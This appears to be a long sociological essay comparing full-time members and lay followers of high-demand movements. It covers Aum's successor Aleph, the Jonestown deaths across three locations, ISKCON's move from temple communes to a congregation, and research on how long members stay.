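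Who leads Aleph now is disputed. The agency says that Asahara's second son has called himself the guru since about 2014 and directs the group's staffing and finances through online meetings, while concealing his role from most members. The Public Security Examination Commission, which decides on restrictions, has accepted that he belongs to Aleph. In Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026), he says he has never been a member and does not believe in Aum. He is suing the government over an attempted inspection of his home.

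On 2 November 2026 the agency asked the commission to extend the surveillance for another three years, its ninth such request. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Agency Requests Renewal of Surveillance on Aum Shinrikyo* (2026), officials had carried out 106 inspections since the last renewal in January 2024. The agency also wants the groups to disclose how they collect money. The current period ends on 31 January 2027.

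## Peoples Temple: Jonestown settlers and members who were elsewhere

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially integrated Christian church, and in 1965 he led about 70 families to northern California. He performed healings, preached against racism and taught what he called "apostolic socialism". On 18 November 1978, 909 people died at the Temple's settlement in Guyana after he told them to take poison. Jones meant this order for everybody, whereas Asahara had given his orders to kill to a few senior disciples. Jones's order went to the settlement, to a Temple house in Guyana's capital, Georgetown, and to San Francisco.

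### Attenders, tithers and communal members

Hall (1988), in *Collective Welfare as Resource Mobilization in Peoples Temple*, writes that reported membership rose from 300 in 1969 to 2,203 in 1972, after the Temple started recruiting in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Temple also reached many people who were not members. At its peak it sent about 11,000 mailings a month, offering anointed oil and lockets with Jones's picture. Many people attended one service and never returned, while others came occasionally and gave money but never joined.

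Inner members gave 25% of their income, and in some cases 50%, which the Temple sometimes called "the commitment". One member of a family might work for the Temple unpaid while another gave a quarter of an outside wage. From the winter of 1975 many San Francisco members "went communal". They handed over their pay and property, moved into shared households and eventually received an allowance of $2 a week. If they needed anything else, they asked for it in a "needs envelope". Hall puts the number of communal households in the city at between 19 and 70.

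Members got a lot in return, including help with welfare offices, taxes and legal problems. Elderly people could pay $30,000 to $40,000 for lifetime care. Hall borrows the term "greedy institution" for a group that makes such total demands. He thinks these investments strengthened Jones's hold, because many members had staked their life savings and their whole future on the Temple. One survivor never expected to get donations back, but believed he could leave with whatever he had not yet given.

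### The move to Guyana

In 1973, the Temple decided to build Jonestown, a farming settlement in Guyana. More than 700 members moved there in the summer of 1977. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple and Jonestown Enclaves Timeline* attributes the rush to a tax audit and a hostile magazine article, while Hall thinks the tax worries were decisive.

By November 1978 about 1,000 members were in or near Guyana. Tim Reiterman, a reporter who visited Jonestown that month, and his co-author John Jacobs put the number of active members left in the United States at one or two hundred (Reiterman and Jacobs, *Holocaust*). On these figures, between 83% and 91% of active members had moved abroad, whereas only about a tenth of Aum's members lived in its communes. Most casual attenders were no longer counted. We can therefore use the events of 18 November mainly to compare committed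 members in different places, and can learn little from them about how lay followers would have responded.

### The members who left that day

Leo Ryan, a California congressman, arrived on 17 November with reporters and relatives of members. The next morning 11 residents said they were going on a picnic and walked out of the settlement. They included the wife and three-year-old son of Joe Wilson, the head of security. Another 16 left openly with Ryan that afternoon. Larry Layton, a loyal member, went with them, pretending to defect.

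The 27 genuine defectors were about 3% of the roughly 950 residents. Charles Krause, a Washington Post reporter in Ryan's party, took the low number as a sign that the community was strong. Gerald Parks, who left with his family, told one of the Temple's lawyers that many more would have come if they had felt free to choose. Parks was probably right, since anyone who wanted to go with Ryan had to say so in front of Jones and possibly leave relatives behind. Stanley Clayton, who worked in the kitchen, did not dare step forward but escaped that night.

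Some of the people who left had been trusted members. Moore (1985) reports in *The Last To Die* that the Parks family virtually ran the medical centre and that Harold Cordell had been an officer of the church.

About a dozen armed men followed Ryan to the airstrip at Port Kaituma and killed him, three journalists and Parks's wife, Patricia. The gunmen made up a little over 1% of the settlement, close to the share of full-time members who took part in the poisonings in Oregon or the murders in Aum.

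### The order in the settlement

At about 5 p.m. Jones gathered everyone in the settlement's open-sided pavilion. He told them that somebody was going to shoot the pilot of Ryan's plane, and that Guyanese soldiers would then arrive and torture any survivors. He claimed he could not control the gunmen. A tape recording preserves the objections of Christine Miller, the one resident who argued at length. She asked whether they could go to the Soviet Union instead, and said that too few people had left to justify 1,200 deaths and that the babies deserved to live. The crowd shouted her down.

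Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple, an online archive, counts seven survivors among the people in the settlement when the deaths began. Of the 916 people there, 99% died. Jones's aides had sent three of the survivors away with money for the Soviet embassy. Hyacinth Thrash, aged 76, stayed in her cabin and seems to have slept through the deaths. Only Clayton, Odell Rhodes and Grover Davis refused and lived. Rhodes left to fetch a stethoscope and then hid, Davis hid in a ditch, and Clayton bluffed his way past a series of guards. Clayton later said he would rather have been shot than kill himself.

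### Suicide or murder

Survivors' accounts support both readings. The children's deaths were murders. Skip Roberts, a senior Guyanese police officer, counted 270, while *Mass suicide at Jonestown*, by History.com's editors, puts the number at about 300, a third of the dead. Some parents gave the poison to their own children, the most extreme form of obedience to an order to harm. Jones had the children poisoned first, which Roberts thought was deliberate because few parents would want to live afterwards.

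There is good evidence that some adults were killed by force. Guyana's chief pathologist found at least 70 people with injection marks. Clayton saw medical staff inject adults who resisted, including Miller, and estimated their number at about 60. Guards surrounded the pavilion, armed at first with guns and later mostly with crossbows.

The evidence of consent is also substantial. Rhodes said that most people died "more or less willingly", though he had watched nurses force the drink on a girl who kept spitting it out. Davis heard nobody say they were unwilling. Only Jones and his nurse, Annie Moore, died of gunshot wounds, and nobody tried to overturn the vat of poison. Roberts thought that by the end the guards, who also took the poison, weren't needed.

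Subtracting the children and the 70 injected people from the 909 dead leaves roughly 540 to 570 adults with no physical sign of force. Some of these adults may have drunk the poison because guards were watching, so they can't all be counted as volunteers. Some of Jones's closest aides chose to be injected, so not every injection was forced. Pathologists carried out fewer than a dozen autopsies, and the exact split between voluntary and forced deaths will probably never be known.

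Jones had held suicide drills before, as part of emergencies he called "White Nights", so everyone was used to lining up for a cup. Some accounts suggest that people thought this was another drill. Rebecca Moore disagrees, because Miller would probably not have argued so strongly against a drill, and Rhodes said the convulsions made the truth obvious. But the first people in line had less evidence than the last that this was not a drill.

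Moore lost two sisters at Jonestown, Annie and Carolyn. She writes that her family wanted to believe Annie had been murdered, but that she came to think Annie had wanted to die. Her conclusion carries some weight, at least for Jones's inner circle, because it was the one she least wanted to reach. An inquest jury in Guyana found that Jones had murdered everyone, but according to Reiterman and Jacobs, the government directed it to. The verdict is right about the children and about the adults whom staff injected by force. For the rest, "suicide" is accurate only if readers are also told that many had just lost their children, believed soldiers were coming and could not safely leave.

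### The house in Georgetown

Alternative Considerations lists 87 survivors in and around Guyana. Of these, 36 began the day in Jonestown and six were elsewhere, which leaves 45 in Georgetown. Another four people died there, so about 49 members were in the city.

Reiterman and Jacobs report that Jones pleaded over the radio for all the members in Georgetown and San Francisco to kill themselves. His son Stephan, aged 19, asked the two radio operators whether Jones had ever demanded this before, and then whether he had called it off. They nodded both times, and Stephan told them to wait. The earlier false alarms may have made people in Jonestown more compliant, but they gave Stephan a reason to delay.

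Blakemore, writing for History.com, reports that Sharon Amos, who was in charge of the house, told Jonestown her group had no means of killing themselves, and that Jonestown began to spell out "knife" in reply before the transmission ended. When police came to the house, Amos killed her two younger children. She and her eldest daughter, Liane, then killed themselves. Amos also ordered Chuck Beikman, another member, to kill a nine-year-old girl. He cut the girl's neck only superficially, and she survived. He later went to prison in Guyana.

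Only six people clearly knew of the order: Amos, Liane, Stephan, the two operators and Lee Ingram, whom Stephan had asked to watch Amos. Stephan had told Amos to keep the news from the rest of the house, and Drake University's *Sharon Amos* describes the others there as unaware of the deaths. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 45 people refused to die. Two of the six who knew obeyed, but the group is far too small to generalise from.

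Amos belonged to the Staff, a small group of women whom Jones relied on for absolute loyalty. Stephan was already disobedient. He was in Georgetown for a basketball tournament, and when Jones ordered the team back to Jonestown before Ryan's visit, the players refused. "We just laughed at the order and said it was dumb," he later said. According to Moore, someone in Jonestown also ordered team members to kill the relatives staying at a Georgetown hotel. They went to the hotel and talked to the relatives but attacked nobody.

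### The message to San Francisco

Early that afternoon, San Francisco time, Amos telephoned Sandy Bradshaw at the Temple's headquarters. She said that some people had gone to see "Mrs. Frazier", a code for death, and that others would be going. She told Bradshaw to do what she could "to even the score".

By this account, Amos reported deaths and called for revenge but did not plainly tell Bradshaw to die. Bradshaw told two colleagues, and they decided they needed more information. Ingram then phoned twice to tell members in San Francisco to ignore the message. Nobody there killed themselves or attacked anyone that day.

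Bradshaw kept her faith in the movement. She later worked as a legal aide and tried, almost alone, to present the good side of the Temple. Her case suggests that a member can stay loyal and still not act on an order. Stephan publicly condemned his father and said he hated him. Michael Prokes, one of the three men sent to the Soviet embassy, praised Jones at a news conference four months later and then killed himself.

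### Comparing the three places

| | Jonestown | Georgetown | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 916 when the deaths began | about 49 | 100 to 200 active in the whole United States |
| How the order came | from Jones in person | by coded radio, to a few people | by telephone through Amos, later cancelled |
| Guards | armed, around the pavilion | none | none |
| Deaths | 909 | 4 | 0 |

Commitment alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Not everyone in Jonestown was devoted. *Stories From Jonestown* describes the crowd in the pavilion on the night of Ryan's visit as a mix of exhausted residents, people who wanted to leave and others who had never been happier. Nearly all of them died. Reiterman and Jacobs believe that at least some of the members in the United States would gladly have taken the poison if they had been in Guyana. If so, some members survived because they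 were elsewhere that day.

In Jonestown, Jones could speak to everyone at once, and anyone who hesitated had to do so in front of their neighbours. The settlement was in the jungle, guards watched the paths, and the leaders kept more than 900 passports in a single box. Members in Georgetown and San Francisco could wait, make a telephone call or walk out into a city.

Isolation cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jim McElvane had been in Jonestown for less than two days when he took the microphone and told Miller that it was over. He must have developed most of his commitment in California.

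Nobody assigned members to the three places at random, so the comparison is also far from an experiment. Drake University's *Survivor Profile* reports that Jones had originally sent Stephan to Guyana because he thought his son might defect. The basketball players were young men with a reason to be in Georgetown, and other members were there for medical treatment. Those still in San Francisco may have included both trusted staff and people reluctant to emigrate.

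The orders also differed. The residents of Jonestown heard Jones in person, learned that his gunmen had killed a congressman, and then watched people die. Bradshaw had one alarming phone call and no instructions she could easily follow. If Jones had been able to speak to the San Francisco congregation for an hour, some members might have obeyed, but there would have been no guards at the door, and they could have called the police.

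## The Hare Krishna movement: from temple residents to a congregation

A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, a holy man from Calcutta, arrived in the United States in 1965 at the age of 69 and founded the International Society for Krishna Consciousness (ISKCON) in New York the following year. Its members, called devotees, worship Krishna as the supreme God. At initiation they promise a guru to chant the Hare Krishna mantra every day for sixteen rounds on a string of 108 beads. They also promise to give up meat, intoxicants, gambling, and sex except to have children. People can keep these promises at home, but in the 1970s nearly all committed devotees in North America lived in or beside a temple. By the early 1990s most had homes of their own, and many worked for ordinary employers.

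The sociologist E. Burke Rochford began studying the Los Angeles devotees in 1975 and published *Hare Krishna in America* in 1985. His later book, *Hare Krishna Transformed* (2007), traces the movement's communal life to San Francisco, where Prabhupada opened a temple in the hippie district of Haight-Ashbury in 1967. The temple won 150 to 200 converts in two years. Most had just arrived in the city and had no settled home, so ISKCON housed them to keep them in the movement.

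### Living on books

Devotees paid for the temples by preaching and selling in public, which they called *sankirtan*. At first they offered incense and magazines in return for donations. From 1971 they sold Prabhupada's translations of Hindu scripture in car parks, shopping malls and airports. By a conservative estimate, the North American communities took in more than $13 million from hardback books alone between 1974 and 1978. Before printing costs, that is about $2.6 million a year, or $72,000 for each of the 36 cities where ISKCON had a base in 1975.

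Sales peaked in 1976 and had fallen to less than a quarter of that level by 1980. The reasons are not entirely clear. American recruitment had begun to fall in 1974, so temples may have been short of new sellers, and press coverage of "cults" had made the public more hostile. Leaders tried selling records, paintings, candles and food instead, but this helped only briefly.

ISKCON's leaders had also passed up other sources of income. Rochford (1997) reports that ISKCON's incense company was reputedly the largest producer in the United States in the mid-1970s. Leaders never backed it, because they thought business was materialistic and would compete with book selling. In 1972 Prabhupada had told some senior disciples that married devotees should live outside the temple and earn money there. Leaders ignored this. They expected anyone who moved out to drift away from Krishna, and temple presidents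 did not want to lose control of people who brought in money. When the book income fell, the temples had no businesses or working householders to support them.

### Marriage and children

Converts to ISKCON in the 1970s were mostly in their early twenties. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, notes that almost none of these recruits had children or elderly relatives to look after, so they were free to travel as missionaries. They were also cheap to support, since each needed little more than food and a place to sleep.

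Prabhupada thought celibacy better for men but allowed his disciples to marry. Temple presidents arranged most of the marriages, often with the temple's income in mind. A president might refuse to find a husband for a woman who was good at selling if marriage would require her to move away. ISKCON sent children to boarding schools from the age of four or five, which was meant to teach them self-control but also freed their parents to go on selling books. A teacher recalled a temple president in New York telling a mother that she could not live in the temple unless she sent her child away to school.

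This arrangement worked only while there was money to pay for it. One longtime member described temples as "overloaded with expensive householders" and said celibate residents asked why they should collect money to support other people's families. Leaders eventually pushed many families out to find jobs and housing. In other families, one spouse wanted to leave. One temple president moved his wife and two young children into a flat that usually had no running water. She told him to resign and get a job or lose his family, and the marriage ended.

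Two surveys show the scale of the change. The first, in 1980, covered devotees living in six large American communities, and the second, in 1991–92, covered 22 communities in the United States and Canada.

| | 1980 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | 53% | 15% |
| Had children | 27% | 70% |
| Worked for ISKCON | 95% | 31% |
| Self-employed or worked for a non-devotee | 2% | 36% |
| Not employed | 0% | 25% |
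| Median age | 26–27 | 37–38 |

Most of the rest worked for devotee-owned businesses. Nearly all those without a job in 1991–92 were women with families, and 72% of them did regular volunteer work for their local community.

The table probably exaggerates the change, because neither sample was random, and the first covered only people living in ISKCON's communities, while the second included members of the wider congregation. But the change was real. In 1975, devotees in Los Angeles thought it scandalous for a family to move even a few blocks from the temple, and called people who did so "fringies". In 1991–92, only 5% of respondents still thought that taking an outside job meant giving in to the material world.

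Most of these people were from the same generation of converts. The median year of joining was 1975 in the first survey and 1976 or 1977 in the second, and the median age rose by about as many years as had passed between them. New recruits with weaker convictions therefore can't explain the move out of the temples. Many people who had once sold books full time now had jobs and children.

### The founder's death and the scandals

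Book sales had already started to fall when Prabhupada died in November 1977, so his death did not cause the decline, but it made members' trust much harder for ISKCON to keep. A few months before he died, he had named eleven disciples to perform initiations on his behalf. After his death, each became a guru with exclusive authority over part of the world. Most became involved in scandals, and when a guru lost his position, thousands of miles of territory could change hands. By 2005, only two of the eleven were still initiating disciples.

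*Back to Prabhupada*, a dissident magazine, counted 104 gurus appointed between 1977 and 2004. It found that 34 had lost their positions and that ISKCON's ruling council, the Governing Body Commission, had disciplined another 14. The dissidents reject the authority of all these gurus, so they had a motive to find many failures, but a high rate is plausible given what happened to the first eleven.

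The boarding schools did even more serious harm. In 1998 ISKCON's youth ministry surveyed 115 former pupils. A quarter said they had suffered sexual abuse for more than a year, and another 29% for between one month and a year. Almost a third said a teacher or an older person had repeatedly hit them hard enough to leave marks. The sample was not random, and former pupils who had been abused may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may be too high for the schools as a whole. Even so, by January 2002 ISKCON's child protection office had received allegations against more than 300 people.

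The leaders' preoccupation with selling probably made the schools worse. They often assigned devotees to teach because they were bad at selling books, not because they were good with children. The schools also depended on income from sales. A teacher in California received $15 a week plus board until the school could no longer afford even that. All of the North American boarding schools had closed by 1986, although three later reopened on a small scale. Parents now had to look after their children themselves, so most could not have gone back to selling books all day even if the temples had been able to house them.

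### What people kept after leaving

In 1995–96 Rochford surveyed 556 people in North America, including 251 who described themselves as full-time members, 145 members of the congregation and 94 former members. Full-time members in this survey could have children, and in some households people worked outside jobs, so they were not quite the same as the temple residents of the 1970s.

Full-time members were more committed to ISKCON and its beliefs than the congregation was, and more involved in both. Full-time members with children were as committed as those without. They chanted, read Prabhupada's books and kept their vows about as well as childless members did, and were just as keen to preach. But they went to fewer temple services, gave less time to voluntary work, and had much less confidence in the gurus and the commission. Rosabeth Kanter, who studied nineteenth-century American communes,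 had argued that family ties weaken commitment to the group. In ISKCON, family ties mainly reduced the time members had for the group and their trust in its leaders.

Rochford also compared 87 former members with 82 members of the congregation. The two groups were equally committed to Krishna, to preaching and to the truth of Prabhupada's commentaries, and they were about equally likely to worship in private and keep their vows. They differed over the leadership:

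- 56% of former members said that distrust of the commission had strongly limited their willingness to stay active, compared with 19% of the congregation.
- 48% said the same about lack of respect for the current gurus, compared with 17%.

Faith came before every other part of life for 78% of former members, but many did not keep all of its practices. Although nine in ten ate no meat, only 57% chanted every day, more than half rarely or never held worship at home, and 61% sometimes had sex for reasons other than having children. Yet 58% said they actively preached to non-devotees at work or in daily life, as high a proportion as among full-time members. This may not mean they were equally keen, since people with ordinary jobs had more non-devotees to talk to.

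These results suggest that people can leave the full-time core and keep their beliefs, but they don't show how often this happens. According to Rochford's summary of the worldwide *Prabhupada Centennial Survey*, of which the North American survey was part, temple presidents and local representatives handed out the questionnaires, so someone who had lost their faith and stopped seeing other devotees was unlikely to get one. People may also have found it easier to blame corrupt gurus for leaving than to admit they were tired of temple life. Still, the survey is good evidence that at least some people rejected the leaders without rejecting the religion, because former members had much less trust than the congregation but very similar beliefs.

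People who left could also keep serving Krishna without obeying ISKCON. During the 1990s nearly 200 members followed Narayana Maharaja, an Indian teacher from the same religious tradition, even though the commission had tried to keep members away from him. ISKCON's leaders could not count on these people, however devout they were.

### Who pays for the core

ISKCON's residents had largely supported themselves by selling books, whereas Sea Org members can draw on fees from Scientology's paying customers. When the books stopped selling, ISKCON had no large body of lay followers to make up the difference. In his worldwide summary, Rochford writes that income from *sankirtan* eventually fell in every case he knew of, usually just as members were starting families and needed more money.

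Many devotees might have stayed if ISKCON had been able to pay them. In the worldwide survey, which drew 1,996 responses from 53 countries, 80% of those with outside jobs said they would work within the movement if it could support them and their families. That answer didn't commit them to anything, though, and in the 1991–92 survey, 61% wanted to run their households independently of ISKCON. Three fifths had also lost trust in its ability to meet their material needs, so it is hard to know how many would have moved back for a salary.

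During the 1980s, leaders in northern Europe tried to limit the expense of supporting families by discouraging marriage, so that devotees would go on selling books. A devotee who had spent many years in Sweden said that people there were only starting to have children in their thirties. This is one person's account, but it suggests that leaders could postpone the expense of families without avoiding it. The survival of a core also depends on more than money. Some of Aum's renunciates carried on after losing their communes in 1995, so a small core can outlast the loss of most of its property.

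ISKCON's householders gained power over the temples once they had money of their own. Many families moved to a farm near Alachua, Florida. The community there grew from about 15 residents in the mid-1980s to some 900 devotees by 2006, when it was ISKCON's largest in North America. In 1991 residents began donating to a fund they controlled instead of to the temple, which let them decide how much the temple received. They started electing a board the next year, and in 2001 the board announced that it no longer accepted the commission's authority. Temple presidents in the 1970s had controlled their residents' food and housing, so a resident who disobeyed had much more to lose than a householder in Alachua.

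### The Indian congregation and temple staff

As devotees left, ISKCON's leaders tried to revive the temples by attracting Hindu immigrants from India. By the mid-2000s, Rochford estimated North American membership at about 50,000, ten times the number of disciples Prabhupada had initiated worldwide. Most of these members cannot have been full-time. Unlike the Unification Church, which became a movement of families largely through its own members' marriages, ISKCON also gained a new congregation of people who had grown up with a related religion.

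Immigrants could worship Krishna at an ISKCON temple without changing their religion or giving up their careers. Rochford argues that their growing influence brought ISKCON closer to ordinary Hinduism and diluted the identity it had developed among Western converts.

A bigger congregation does not necessarily provide people to cook, clean, run services and manage the building every day. Reliable recent figures on temple staff are hard to find, but the shortage was already visible in the 1990s. In 1994, all but one of the communities in an international sample had more congregational members than full-time residents who depended on the temple. A few years later, Rochford described staff shortages in many temples and argued that ISKCON therefore needed women in responsible posts. By then, more women were becoming temple presidents.

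## How long full-time members and lay followers stay

Most people who join a high-demand group full time leave within a few years, but a minority stay for decades. Estimates of the typical stay depend on whom researchers count and how they define leaving.

### Studies of people who joined

A group's membership total can stay steady while many people join and leave. Newcombe makes this point in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups* and treats voluntary leaving as an ordinary event. Barker (1986) estimated in *Religious Movements*, a review of research since Jonestown, that the Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it in the 1970s. On these estimates, the average member served at most 3.3 years during the decade, since 10,000 members serving for ten years would total 100,000 years, divided among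 30,000 people. The true average must have been well below that, because the church had only a couple of hundred Western members in 1970. This calculation excludes the time some members served in the 1980s.

The Family, a communal Christian movement formerly called the Children of God, kept a smaller share of its recruits. Richardson writes in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that more than 57,000 young people joined it over 25 years and that it then had about 3,000 adult members, about 5% of the number who had joined. Some of the 3,000 may have been members' grown-up children, so the share of recruits who stayed may have been even lower.

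Richardson uses these losses to argue against claims of brainwashing, since techniques as powerful as critics describe should have produced much larger groups. This is a good argument against the idea that a movement can hold anyone it recruits, but it doesn't explain why the remaining 3,000 stayed.

Studies of one movement miss people who tried several groups, and they often miss those who left after a month. A survey of the general population can reach both. *Participation rates in new religious and para religious movements* (Bird and Reimer, 1978) reports such a survey in Montreal, and Richardson cites the 1982 version of this work as part of his evidence that most participants stay only briefly. But "para-religious" movements include groups that sell self-development courses, and someone who finishes a meditation course stops taking part without having quit a group. The Montreal results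 therefore bear more on clients and lay followers than on people living in communes.

Survey wording also matters. In *Religion and Identity*, Chagnon reports a poll in which 5.4% of Quebec's population were current or former participants in an Eastern-inspired movement. The figure combines both groups, so it can't be used to work out how many had left.

About 90% of the young people who leave home for high-demand groups come back, according to a Kirkus review of *Radical Departures* by the Canadian psychoanalyst Saul Levine. Levine's nine case histories cover people aged 16 to 26 who joined groups as different as the Children of God, an Orthodox yeshiva in Jerusalem and an Italian cadre in the style of the Red Brigades. He saw their sudden departure as a rehearsal for growing up and leaving home. If he was right, many recruits left because membership had served its purpose for them, whatever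 the group did to keep them.

The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God with 45 who were still members, using a questionnaire and an interview of one to two hours with each. *Leaving Cults* (1991), a review of Wright's book of the same name, objected that he had found the leavers by advertising on college campuses and asking them for further names, that the movements had provided access to the members, and that he did not report how long the leavers had been out. Even perfect samples could not have given an exit rate, because Wright chose to study equal numbers of leavers and members. His design is better suited to finding out why people leave. For example, couples who fell in love tended to leave, which may be one reason Unification Church and Hare Krishna leaders wanted to arrange marriages themselves.

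This research is often summarized as showing that people stay for two years. Parr and Wilson, citing a later survey of the field by Wright, report in *Leaving the Cooneyites* that people who join sects from outside are, on average, 20 years old and stay for two years.

### Early losses and a durable remnant

A short average stay is compatible with a core of veterans. Suppose that 10 of 100 workshop guests join a movement and that 4 of them are still members two years later, which is close to what Barker found in London. If every member has the same chance of leaving in any year, the movement keeps 40% of its joiners over two years. It therefore keeps the square root of 0.4, or about 63%, each year and loses 37%. The half-life, or the time in which half the joiners leave, is

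2 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.4) ≈ 1.5 years.

Joiners probably differ a good deal in how likely they are to leave, though. In a hypothetical group of 100 joiners, 70 have a 60% chance of leaving each year and 30 have a 5% chance. After two years, about 11 of the first group (70 × 0.4²) and 27 of the second (30 × 0.95²) remain, or 38 in all.

| Years after joining | Members left, if all leave at the same rate | Members left, if 70 leave quickly and 30 slowly |
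|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 57 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 |
| 5 | 10 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 11 |

A researcher who followed the joiners for two years could hardly tell the two movements apart. After ten years, one movement would have 1 of its original 100 joiners left, and the mixed one would have 18. Half the joiners in the mixed movement leave within about 1.3 years, but the average stay is about 6.6 years because a few people stay for a very long time.

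A figure like Levine's 90% therefore means little without the period it covers. If everyone leaves at the same rate, 90% have gone after five years, but in the mixed group it takes about 21 years.

The illustration overestimates how many recruits The Family kept. If its 57,000 recruits had arrived evenly over 25 years and left at the rates of the mixed group, it would have had about 11,000 members at the end instead of 3,000. Either far fewer than 30% of its recruits were long-stayers, or the long-stayers left much faster than 5% a year.

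In the mixed group, the share of members who leave falls from 44% in the first year to 9% in the fifth, although no individual has become more loyal. This is a selection effect: the members most likely to leave quickly have already left. The same decline would appear if the group gradually won people over.

Members may also become more attached as they stay. Twist, who has studied minority religions for nearly two decades, notes in *How beliefs may come and go* that some people stay for life in groups with high turnover. Leaving gets harder for a member who has a spouse and children in the group and has cut ties outside it. To separate growing attachment from selection, a researcher needs to know what people were like when they arrived.

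The economic historian John Murray used the records of one community of Shakers, a celibate American sect whose members lived communally, to estimate who was likely to leave in the following year. Entrants born in cities were more likely to leave than those born in the countryside, and by the middle of the nineteenth century literate members were more likely to leave than illiterate ones. For people who joined as adults, birthplace and literacy were settled before the Shakers could influence them. City-born and literate people may have had better prospects elsewhere, and so given up more by staying.

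A steady exit rate of 5% a year is also too simple for the long-stayers. Barker observed in 1986 that members who had joined in the early 1970s were reaching their late thirties with partners and children. They had once been happy to serve thousands of miles from home but were now less willing to go on missions that disrupted their families, and some wanted a more settled career. In ISKCON, much of a generation went through this change at about the same time. The exit rate from a core of young recruits may therefore be high at first, fall for several years, and rise again when they have families.

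### What samples of former members leave out

Much of what researchers know about length of stay comes from former members, and the estimates depend heavily on how researchers found them. Langone (2005) compares two American surveys that both relied on former members to pass on the questionnaire. The average stay was 2.7 years among 426 people in the earlier survey, published in 1986, and 6.7 years among just over 300 people in Langone's own survey, published in 1992.

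The two samples differed in ways that affect length of stay. The Unification Church accounted for 44% of respondents in the 1986 survey and 5% in Langone's. About 70% of the 1986 respondents had gone through deprogramming, in which relatives or people they hired held a member, often by force, until he or she renounced the faith. In Langone's survey, 13% had been deprogrammed and 60% had left without any outside intervention. Deprogramming cuts a stay short, so the 2.7 years partly reflect how quickly parents acted. The later survey could also include longer stays because more time had passed since the movements grew in the early 1970s.

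Langone's figure is probably too high for the typical recruit. In his sample, 43% had held some leadership position, but most people who pass through a movement can't have been leaders. Parr and Wilson report that people who leave within a year tend to do so quietly, while longer-serving members tend to announce their departure, so records of departures will also overrepresent long stays.

Samples of former members also leave out everybody who never left, which makes the average length of stay too low. Suppose ten people join, and five years later six have left after an average of 1.5 years and four are still members. A survey of only those who left gives an average of 1.5 years, but including the other four, who have each stayed five years so far, raises it to at least 2.9. Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which treats a current member's service as a minimum. It needs a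 list of entrants, such as Barker had for her London workshop guests.

Former members' opinions also vary with how they left. Barker reports that voluntary leavers were considerably less critical than people who had been deprogrammed. In *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates* (1999), Introvigne surveyed former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric philosophical movement, in France. His later Bitter Winter article, *Are Second-Generation Apostates from the Unification Church Reliable*, reports that 71.6% of the 120 respondents were ordinary leavetakers, who go without much conflict, 16.7% were defectors, who typically negotiate their departure, and 11.7% were apostates, who turn against their old group.

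Introvigne is a prominent defender of new religious movements, and the angriest leavers may have ignored his questionnaire. But even if the true share of apostates was twice what he found, a journalist who spoke only to apostates would miss three quarters of the people who had left.

### Lay followers drift

Lay followers seldom leave on a definite date, and some come back. Suppose a woman attends from 1980 to 1985, stops but stays on the mailing list, and returns in 1990. In 1995 her tenure is fifteen years counted from her first visit, ten counting only the years she attended, and five counting only the current spell. Comparing religions is harder still because churches differ in how they decide who is a member, which is partly why *Growing an Ideology* (Chalverus and Thomas, 2011) covers only the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

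A movement's average age gives an indirect measure of turnover. Barker points out that when many people leave and young recruits replace them, the average age rises by less than a year each year. In ISKCON's North American communities, the median age rose by almost a year each year during the 1980s, which suggests that turnover was low.

Lay followers may stay longer than full-time members because their weaker tie demands so little of them. The Cooneyites, a strict Christian sect also known as the Two-by-Twos, offer some support for this. Their preachers, called workers, are celibate and live in poverty. Ordinary members have outside jobs and are expected at about three meetings a week. Parr and Wilson interviewed seven former members in New Zealand, all lay, whose membership had lasted between twenty and forty years.

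A lay follower who attends five hours of meetings a week for thirty years gives 7,800 hours. A full-time fundraiser who works 80 hours a week and leaves after eighteen months gives about 6,200. A leader with an urgent project can make more use of the fundraiser's hours, because they come within a short period and he decides how to use them.

However, a tie that demands little is usually easy to break. Aum's lay following shrank by more than its core between 1995 and 2025, while in ISKCON the core shrank and the congregation grew. The difference may be due to the kind of trouble each group had. ISKCON ran out of money to support its residents, which did little harm to families with their own income. Aum fell into public disgrace and the authorities later restricted its meeting places, and both affected followers living at home too. Lay followers seem likely to outlast full-time members in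 a movement that is short of money, and to leave sooner than them in one that is in public disgrace.

### Fixed terms

Some organisations avoid the problem of keeping full-time members by asking them to serve for only a limited period. The Mormon church sends young men on full-time missions for two years and young women for eighteen months. Missionaries live away from home under strict rules, then return home to study, work and marry as lay members.

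A two-year term is close to the average stay in an open-ended movement, which is about 2.2 years in the constant-rate example above. But a church with fixed terms knows roughly when each missionary will finish and can plan for a replacement. A missionary who goes home on time has kept a promise, whereas a Sea Org member who leaves has broken a billion-year pledge and may lose contact with relatives. The missionary is therefore much more likely to leave on good terms and remain a lay follower.

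Fixed terms also attract people who would never commit for life, including those with careers in mind. But missionaries on two-year terms leave just when they have become good at the work, so a church that used only short-term missionaries would have no veterans to train or lead them. Scientology uses both arrangements, with fixed terms for local staff and an open-ended commitment for the Sea Org.

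### People raised in the movement

Most of these figures describe people who joined as young adults. For people born into a movement, the starting date is debatable. Cooneyite children attend meetings with their parents and become full members when they choose to "profess", between 16 and 18. Someone who leaves at 30 has been a member for 30 years counting from birth, but for 12 to 14 counting from when they professed.

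Growing up in a movement could make people stay longer, as it may have done in the Sea Org, but the opposite happened among the Shakers, who took in orphans and children whose parents had joined. Parr and Wilson, citing Murray, report that these children did not stay as long in adulthood as people who had joined as adults, and that the longer they had spent with the Shakers as children, the more likely they were to leave. Unlike adult converts, who had chosen a celibate communal life knowing something of the alternatives, the children could not choose until they grew up.

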